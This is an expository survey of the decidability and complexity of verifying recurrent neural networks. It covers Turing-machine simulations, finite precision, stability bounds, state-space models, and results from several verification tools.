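Verification queries usually cover a whole box of inputs, and almost no point in a box is the code of a tape. For instance, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which contains the forbidden digits 0 and 2. The network still runs on such a point, and it might reach the unwanted region even though the machine it simulates never halts. We then couldn't use the answer to the query to determine whether the machine halts.

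The network cannot first replace each point with a valid code. Bournez and colleagues prove that any continuous function from a box to the set of codes is constant, because a box is in one piece and a continuous function cannot jump the gap between any two codes.

Their network therefore detects invalid points instead of correcting them. It has four coordinates. The first holds the left part of the tape, the second holds the machine's state followed by the right part, the third is for intermediate results, and the fourth is a flag that starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network checks the first digit of each part of the tape with the function

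$$\mathrm{err}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 - |z - \tfrac52|\big), \qquad z = 4x$$

For $z$ between 0 and 4, this is zero exactly when $z$ lies in $[1, 2]$ or $[3, 4]$, the ranges for the digits 1 and 3. The network also checks that the state is valid. It then sets the flag to the largest of its old value and the new errors, so the flag never falls. The point 1/8 gives $z = 1/2$ and an error of 1/2, so the flag stays at 1/2 or above from then on.

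Each check covers only the next digit because no finite ReLU network can recognise in one pass exactly which numbers are codes. If the head keeps moving right, the number 55/64 passes three checks. Then no digits remain, so $x$ is 0 and the error is 1. A valid tape must be infinite. The word 101 followed by endless 0s has the code 83/96, which passes every check.

The query itself then needs only two boxes. Take a machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, that starts in state 0 and accepts a tape by reaching state 3. One base-4 digit at the front of the second coordinate records the state, so the boxes are

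$$\text{start:}\ \ 0 \le x_1 \le 1,\ \ 0 \le x_2 \le \tfrac14,\ \ x_3 = x_4 = 0 \qquad\quad \text{target:}\ \ \tfrac34 \le x_2 \le 1,\ \ x_4 = 0$$

(The left part of the tape, $x_1$, can start with any value. This does no harm if the machine never moves left of its starting cell.)

Some point in the starting box reaches the target box exactly when the machine accepts some tape. If the machine accepts a tape, the code of that tape is in the starting box, and the network simulates the machine and reaches the target with the flag at 0. Conversely, suppose a point in the starting box reaches the target. The flag is 0 there, so it was 0 at every earlier step, and every digit the machine read was a 1 or a 3. The machine has read only finitely many digits by then. Replacing the unread digits with 1s gives a valid tape without changing the run, so the machine accepts that tape.

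The network is only four neurons wide because it changes one number at a time. Two neurons compute the change, the third holds the other number and the fourth holds the flag. The network therefore needs many layers, but their number grows only polynomially with the size of the machine.

Undecidability does not depend on the flag. In their main proof of undecidability, Bournez and colleagues start the network from a single point that encodes an empty tape. The flag matters when the number of steps is limited, because the difficulty then lies in finding a suitable starting point in the box.

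### Limits on the number of steps

For these width-4 networks, Bournez and colleagues determine how hard it is to decide whether any point in one box reaches another within $T$ steps. The answer depends on whether there is a limit $T$ and how the query writes it:

| Limit on steps | Difficulty | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | Among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time |
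| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | Among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in exponential time |
| None | Undecidable | No algorithm answers every query |

Unary notation writes a number as that many strokes, so a limit of 180 steps takes 180 symbols. In binary, 180 is 10110100, which takes eight. Checking 180 steps takes the same work in either notation, but complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the query, and the binary query is much shorter. Doubling the limit to 360 adds 180 strokes in unary but only one digit in binary. A limit of a trillion steps can be written in about 40 binary digits, and unrolling the network that far would take a trillion copies.

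When the limit is written in unary, the unrolled network is only polynomially larger than the query, so the problem is ordinary feedforward verification. A computer can check a "yes" answer by running the network from a proposed starting point, which is fast only if the point doesn't have too many digits. Bournez and colleagues show that a short enough point always exists when the answer is "yes". Fixing which neurons are active in a successful run leaves only linear inequalities, and these have a solution with few digits. When the limit is written in binary, the run can be exponentially long, so the same check can take exponential time.

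NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems. Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of starting point. If a Turing machine has a fixed tape and a limit written in binary, a program can run the machine, which takes exponential time but requires no guessing.

A recurrent network whose step limit is written in unary can be unrolled, so the theorem also covers ordinary feedforward networks. Verifying a single pass through a deep network is NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for networks of width 1, and its difficulty is unknown for width 2. With no limit on the steps, even estimating a recurrent network's worst-case output to within an error below 1/4 is undecidable.

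### Exact numbers and later inputs

The theorem assumes that all weights and inputs are rational numbers and that the network computes with them exactly. The construction depends on this exactness because removing a digit multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. After 180 removals, an error would be about $2 \times 10^{108}$ times as large.

The theorem also concerns networks that receive no input after the start, unlike the speech and control networks in earlier sections. No algorithm can verify every recurrent network with inputs either, because setting the input weights $W$ to 0 in the usual update makes a network ignore its inputs. Such an algorithm would therefore have to verify the networks in the theorem too, which is impossible. A particular network with inputs may still be easy to verify.

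The result also holds for networks that stop when their input ends. The machines that Marzouk defines take one step per symbol, so a word of $n$ symbols gives a run of $n$ steps. Suppose the alphabet has a single symbol, which the network ignores, and the network accepts a word if the simulated machine has halted by the end of it. The network then accepts at least one word exactly when the machine halts, so deciding whether it accepts any word is the halting problem. Each run is finite, but checking a property for words of every length involves infinitely many runs.

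### From a deep block to a standard recurrent cell

The width-4 network passes its state through many layers before it starts again, while a standard recurrent cell applies only one layer per step. A standard cell can still do the same computation if it has more neurons and takes more steps. Suppose the deep network has three layers with weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. Give the cell one group of neurons $z_i$ for each layer, and let each group pass its values to the next:

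$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \\ z_3 \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & A_1 \\ A_2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & A_3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \\ z_3 \end{pmatrix} \right), \qquad A_i = \begin{pmatrix} W_i & b_i \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each group has four neurons for the values and a fifth that is 1 when the group is in use and 0 otherwise. The fifth neuron supplies the bias, so unused groups stay at 0. The starting state goes into $z_3$, and three steps later $z_3$ holds the output of the deep network, which the last ReLU leaves unchanged because the outputs lie between 0 and 1. A network with $D$ layers becomes a cell with $5D$ neurons that takes $D$ steps per pass. Verification is therefore still undecidable for standard cells, but this construction does not show this for width 4.

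Cotterell and colleagues build a standard cell directly. Its activation function limits every value to the range from 0 to 1, which two ReLUs can also do. They first use a hidden state of 21 numbers to simulate a machine with one stack, a store in which only the top symbol is accessible. A second stack makes the machine as powerful as a Turing machine, because the two stacks can hold the left and right parts of the tape.

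Their cell updates four times for each step of the machine. The first update identifies the symbol at the top of the stack, and the second combines it with the current input symbol. The third computes every possible change to the stack and zeroes the ones that do not apply. The fourth copies the remaining result back into the stack. The cell has the usual input term, which can be set to 0 as above.

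### Why convolution stays decidable

For images of a given size, a convolutional ReLU network converts into one finite feedforward network, so verifying it stays decidable. A recurrent network unrolls into a different feedforward network for each number of steps, and none of these networks works for every number of steps.

Verification can remain decidable even when a network reuses the same weights without limit. A convolutional network without fully connected layers can process images of any size, applying its kernels at more positions as the images grow. But with a fixed number of layers, each output value depends only on a window of limited size. Answering a query about any one output value, for images of every size, therefore requires checking only a finite number of window layouts, including those cut off by the edge of the image. In a recurrent network, each result feeds into the next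 step, so an output can depend on arbitrarily many earlier steps.

This contrast is certain only for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions. For feedforward networks with the sigmoid or tanh, nobody knows whether verification is decidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to an open problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Convolutions in these networks can still be converted exactly, so they add no further obstacle.

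Allowing a small tolerance in the outputs avoids Tarski's question. Bournez and colleagues show that this version of verification is NP-complete for the sigmoid, tanh and most other common smooth activation functions, even for networks of width 6. The result holds for a single pass and for repeated passes when the limit on their number is written in unary. They leave open how hard the problem is when the limit is written in binary.

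## Whether the impossibility result reaches networks in use

The proof that no algorithm can verify every recurrent network assumes numbers of unlimited precision and runs of unlimited length, and no real device has either. Researchers therefore disagree about how much the proof explains the weak results of recurrent verifiers. Some think the results are weak because a network that can run any program is as hard to analyse as any program. Others think the proof concerns contrived networks, and that verifiers fail on trained networks because the bounds they compute are loose.

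Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, lean towards the first view. They prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a recurrent ReLU network and a weighted finite automaton give every word the same weight, so no algorithm can always confirm that an automaton extracted from a network is exact. They conclude that the more a class of networks can compute, the harder it must be to interpret. But they describe work by researchers who find the theoretical model "unrealistic" and study networks with limited memory instead.

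### Numbers with finitely many digits

A computer stores each hidden value in a fixed number of bits, often 32, which limits the length of the tape in the Turing machine construction. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for a tape of only 12 symbols.

A recurrent network that stores its hidden state in a fixed number of bits has finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. A program could in principle verify it for every sequence length by listing all the states the network can reach. If the toy network that keeps a running total receives only inputs of 1, its total grows forever in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, the total stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 gives a number that rounds back to the same value.

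Listing the states is hopeless even for small networks. Eight hidden units of 32 bits each have

$$2^{8 \cdot 32} = 2^{256} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{77}$$

possible states. The network may reach only a tiny fraction of them, but finding out which ones is the verification problem itself.

A better algorithm can save memory, as Alsmann and Lange (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*. If a run has more steps than the network has states, it must visit some state twice. Cutting out the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter run with the same ending. A search for a violation can therefore ignore runs longer than the number of states. It can guess the inputs one at a time and store only the current state and a step counter, which take about 256 bits each in the example. (A standard theorem removes the guessing at the cost of squaring the memory.)

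Alsmann and Lange apply this argument to state-space models, a kind of recurrent network described below, but it works for any recurrent network with a fixed number of bits. The argument places the problem in PSPACE because the search needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Low precision still does not make verification easy in the worst case. Alsmann and Lange prove that even when every number has only six bits, verifying some state-space models is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, for which the known algorithms take exponential time.

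The verification problem becomes undecidable again if the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. This growth is very slow, since counting to a million takes 20 bits and counting to a trillion takes 40. Real hardware already has enough bits for any practical run, as a 64-bit counter that goes up a billion times per second takes almost 600 years to overflow. Finite precision therefore makes the problem decidable but not much easier in practice.

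### Networks that forget

Verification becomes easier if the network gradually forgets its past. Take

$$h_t = \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + x_t$$

and compare two runs whose inputs differ by at most $\delta$ at each step. If $e_t$ is the difference between their states, then

$$|e_t| \le \tfrac12 |e_{t-1}| + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |e_t| \le \frac{|e_0|}{2^t} + 2\delta$$

The starting difference halves at every step, and the input differences together contribute at most $2\delta$, however long the sequence is. If the factor were 1 instead of ½, they could contribute up to $t\delta$ after $t$ steps.

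The plain recurrent update behaves the same way if the spectral norm of $H$ is below 1, because ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two vectors. Such a network cannot run the Turing machine construction, which multiplies differences by 4 whenever it removes a digit. Stability also lets a verifier replace an infinite horizon with a finite one, because the effect of the starting state fades almost to nothing. The "maximal" search of Hosseini and colleagues exploits this kind of fading.

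The number of steps needed depends on how fast differences between the network's states shrink. Reducing a difference of 12 to less than 0.001 takes 14 steps if each step multiplies it by ½, but 935 steps if the factor is 0.99. Some tasks also rule out this kind of stability. To store one bit of its input indefinitely, a network has to keep two states apart, which it cannot do if all differences shrink toward zero.

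Gated cells have a similar problem. Humphries and Midgley (2026) point out in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that published stability results for GRUs and LSTMs contain a factor like $1/(1-g)$, where $g$ is an upper limit on how much of the old state a gate retains. This factor is 2 for $g = 0.5$ and 100 for $g = 0.99$, so these guarantees are weakest for cells with long memories.

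### RNN-SDP and the starting state

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, by Hamelbeck and Schiffer, tests how tight bounds on stable networks can be. Their method, RNN-SDP, computes a Lipschitz constant for the network's last output. This constant covers changes to the starting state as well as to the inputs, whereas most earlier methods assume a known starting state.

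RNN-SDP unrolls the network for $N$ steps and applies the LipSDP method to the result. With $m$ inputs and $n$ hidden units, the matrix in the semidefinite program has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows. For three inputs, 32 hidden units and 100 steps, the matrix has 3,532 rows. The method solves one problem for each length up to $N$ and takes the largest Lipschitz constant, so that the result covers the output at every step.

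Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. They penalised spectral norms above 1 and stopped training only when the norm was below 1. To check the bounds, they used gradient ascent to search for pairs of sequences that produce the largest change in output. At one step, the certified constant was less than 1% above the largest value found. For long sequences, up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above.

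Ten million random pairs gave much lower values, especially for long sequences. In the worst pair the search found for 100 steps, the inputs were the same until near the end, which is rare in random pairs. Testing with random noise would therefore make these networks look more robust than they are.

The constant was largest for the shortest sequences and levelled off after about ten steps. A variant of the example above, $h_t = \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + \tfrac1{10} x_t$, shows how this can happen. After one step, the constant for the starting state and input together is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.01} \approx 0.51$. After five steps, the effect of the starting state has mostly faded, and the constant is 0.12. Errors in the starting state matter most for controllers that keep restarting their model to predict a few steps ahead, because each prediction is too short for the errors to fade.

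These results show that bounds can stay useful over 100 steps. But these networks were trained to forget, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not say how many hidden units the networks had, so it is unclear how far the results extend to larger networks.

### Asking for less than a proof

Accepting a less precise answer can also avoid undecidability. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that an algorithm can always approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that a network and an automaton assign to the same word, provided the network's probabilities add up to 1 over all words. To see why, suppose the automaton's probabilities also add up to 1. A program can go through the words, shortest first, until those it has checked have a total probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ in both models. Every remaining word then has a probability below $\varepsilon$ in both, so its two probabilities differ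 by less than $\varepsilon$.

This guarantee hardly constrains long words, because each has a tiny probability anyway. The calculation can also take a long time, because approximating the difference is NP-hard even over a finite set of words. Marzouk and de la Higuera say that their proof technique extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision.

RNN-ProVe, the sampling method in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimates how common failures are among the hidden states that a trained classifier accepts as reachable. Its developers, Marzari and Marchesini, tested it on GRU-based agents that cross a grid without hitting obstacles or push a box together.

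The table shows average results with a million samples and 99% confidence. The baseline adapts POPQORN's linear bounds and uses the same classifier. The last column shows the estimate when every sampled hidden state counts as reachable.

| Task | GRU units | RNN-ProVe estimate | Error margin, percentage points | Baseline | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 1.43% | 23.87% |
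| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | timed out | 4.94% |
| Box, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | not tested | not tested |
| Box, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | not tested | not tested |

Most violations on the smallest grid disappear once the classifier removes hidden states that the agent would not reach. On the 8 by 8 grid, RNN-ProVe took 0.02 seconds, not counting the classifier's training, while the baseline took 1,051 seconds.

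The 13% on that grid is the share of accepted hidden states from which the agent chooses an unwanted action, averaged over situations and trained agents. It is not the probability that a run ends in a collision. The share counts all accepted hidden states equally, however rarely the agent reaches them.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. In the three larger tasks, the error margin exceeds the estimated share of violations, so the true share could be zero or more than twice the estimate. The method also reports violations as a share of accepted hidden states, whereas the theorem concerns their share of all hidden states. On the 4 by 4 grid, the method accepted only 13% of the samples, so the two shares differ by a factor of about eight.

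Classifier errors can also shift the estimate by more than the roughly 2 percentage points the proof allows for. On the 16 by 16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of validation cases, and the method accepted 12.7% of the samples. If the same error rate applied to the samples, all the mistakes could fall in or around the accepted group and shift the estimate by up to 1.64/12.7, or about 13 percentage points.

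Marzari and Marchesini defend estimation by proving that computing the exact share is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. But their proof uses a single time step, where the network is feedforward, so it does not show that recurrence causes the difficulty. Their method is useful for finding situations in which an agent often fails, but ruling out rare failures would take far more samples. Reducing the sampling error alone to 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 265 million accepted hidden states.

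### Linear state updates

State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear state update, such as $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$. Nonlinear functions act only on the output of each step, before it passes to the next layer. If $A$ and $B$ are fixed, the state is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the halving example, starting from zero,

$$h_3 = x_3 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_1$$

A verifier can use these weights to compute exact bounds on each entry of the state for any chosen length, so the recurrence adds no relaxation error.

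*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses such exact bounds to check a small classifier of toxic text over 64 steps. Even exact bounds could prove little, because the toxic examples that the network classified correctly scored on average only 0.14 from the decision boundary. Changing the numbers that represent the words by up to 0.001 could typically move the score by 0.11 to 0.18. The exact method also does not apply to models whose update depends on the input, such as Mamba, a state-space model that computes $A$ and $B$ from each input.

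A linear update does not make verification decidable either. Alsmann and Lange prove this with a Minsky machine, which has a finite set of states and two counters and is as powerful as a Turing machine. The state-space model does not run the machine. Instead, its input describes a supposed run, and the model checks it:

1. The first layer adds up the changes to each counter.
2. The second layer recovers the previous machine state using $h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$. With inputs of 0 and 1, the stored value before each step is at least 1 if the last input was 1, and at most 1/3 if it was 0. A feedforward part then checks the current step against the machine's rules.
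3. The third layer adds up the errors.

The model accepts if there are no errors and the run ends in the machine's final state. It therefore accepts some input if and only if the machine halts. This construction needs layers that keep totals forever, so it does not work if every layer gradually loses the information it has stored.

The next table shows how hard it is to decide whether any input makes the model accept. In the last column, each state entry is multiplied by its own factor, which may depend on the input:

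| Restriction | Fixed update | Input-dependent update |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits, at least six | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

When the number of bits is constant, a model with a fixed update may be easier to verify than one whose update depends on the input, because nobody has shown that it is as hard. Without restrictions, or with a length limit in unary, verification falls into the same class for both kinds of model.

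### A bound for Mamba at every length

Humphries and Midgley study the input-dependent update in Mamba-type models. Each state entry, or cell, follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed positive number and the model computes $c_t$ and the timescale $\Delta_t > 0$ from the input. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and $c_t$. If every $c_t$ lies between $-M$ and $M$ and the state starts there, it stays there. The verifier gets an inductive invariant without having to search for one.

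They then compare two runs that start from the same state in this range. Suppose the timescales differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$ at each step, and the values of $c_t$ by at most $\eta$. At every length,

$$|h_t - \tilde h_t| \le \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

For $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.020, and they prove that no bound based on these three numbers alone can be lower than about 0.010. Unlike the stability results for gated cells, this result does not require a minimum rate of forgetting, because when $a_t$ is close to 1, old differences fade slowly but the step also adds very little new difference.

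The bound is much looser for whole blocks of cells. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock market data and tested sequences of up to 5,000 steps. Their block bounds were about 300,000 to 3 million times as large as the changes that gradient attacks found. For one block, the bound guarantees that the output moves by less than 1 only if every input value moves by less than about one ten-millionth.

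Most of this looseness comes from covering every possible input. When Humphries and Midgley instead computed bounds around particular sequences, the bounds for small changes were at most 12.7 times the attack values. This suggests that local robustness proofs for such models may be feasible, although a local bound covers only the sequence it was computed for.

### The largest proofs so far

Existing tools already struggle at fixed sequence lengths. The number of cases and the accumulated relaxation error can explain those failures, but undecidability cannot, because verification of ReLU networks is decidable when the length is fixed.

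The table compares some of the largest recurrent networks and longest horizons in the published proofs discussed so far:

| Verifier | Recurrent part | Length covered | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Four LSTM layers of 256 units | One fixed length | Local robustness |
| RnnVerify | Up to eight memory units per layer | Up to 20 steps, or 180 on a smaller network | Local robustness |
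| Zhang and colleagues | Seven units | 110 steps | Correct decisions |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Two layers of 16 units | Every length | Safety of a controller |
| Humphries and Midgley | Two blocks of 2,048 cells | Every length | A loose limit on sensitivity |

The networks with useful safety proofs for every length are far smaller than those with robustness proofs for one length. The rows are otherwise hard to compare because the developers mostly trained their own test networks and chose their own properties. The VNN-COMP results discussed earlier do not help with this comparison because they come from feedforward networks.
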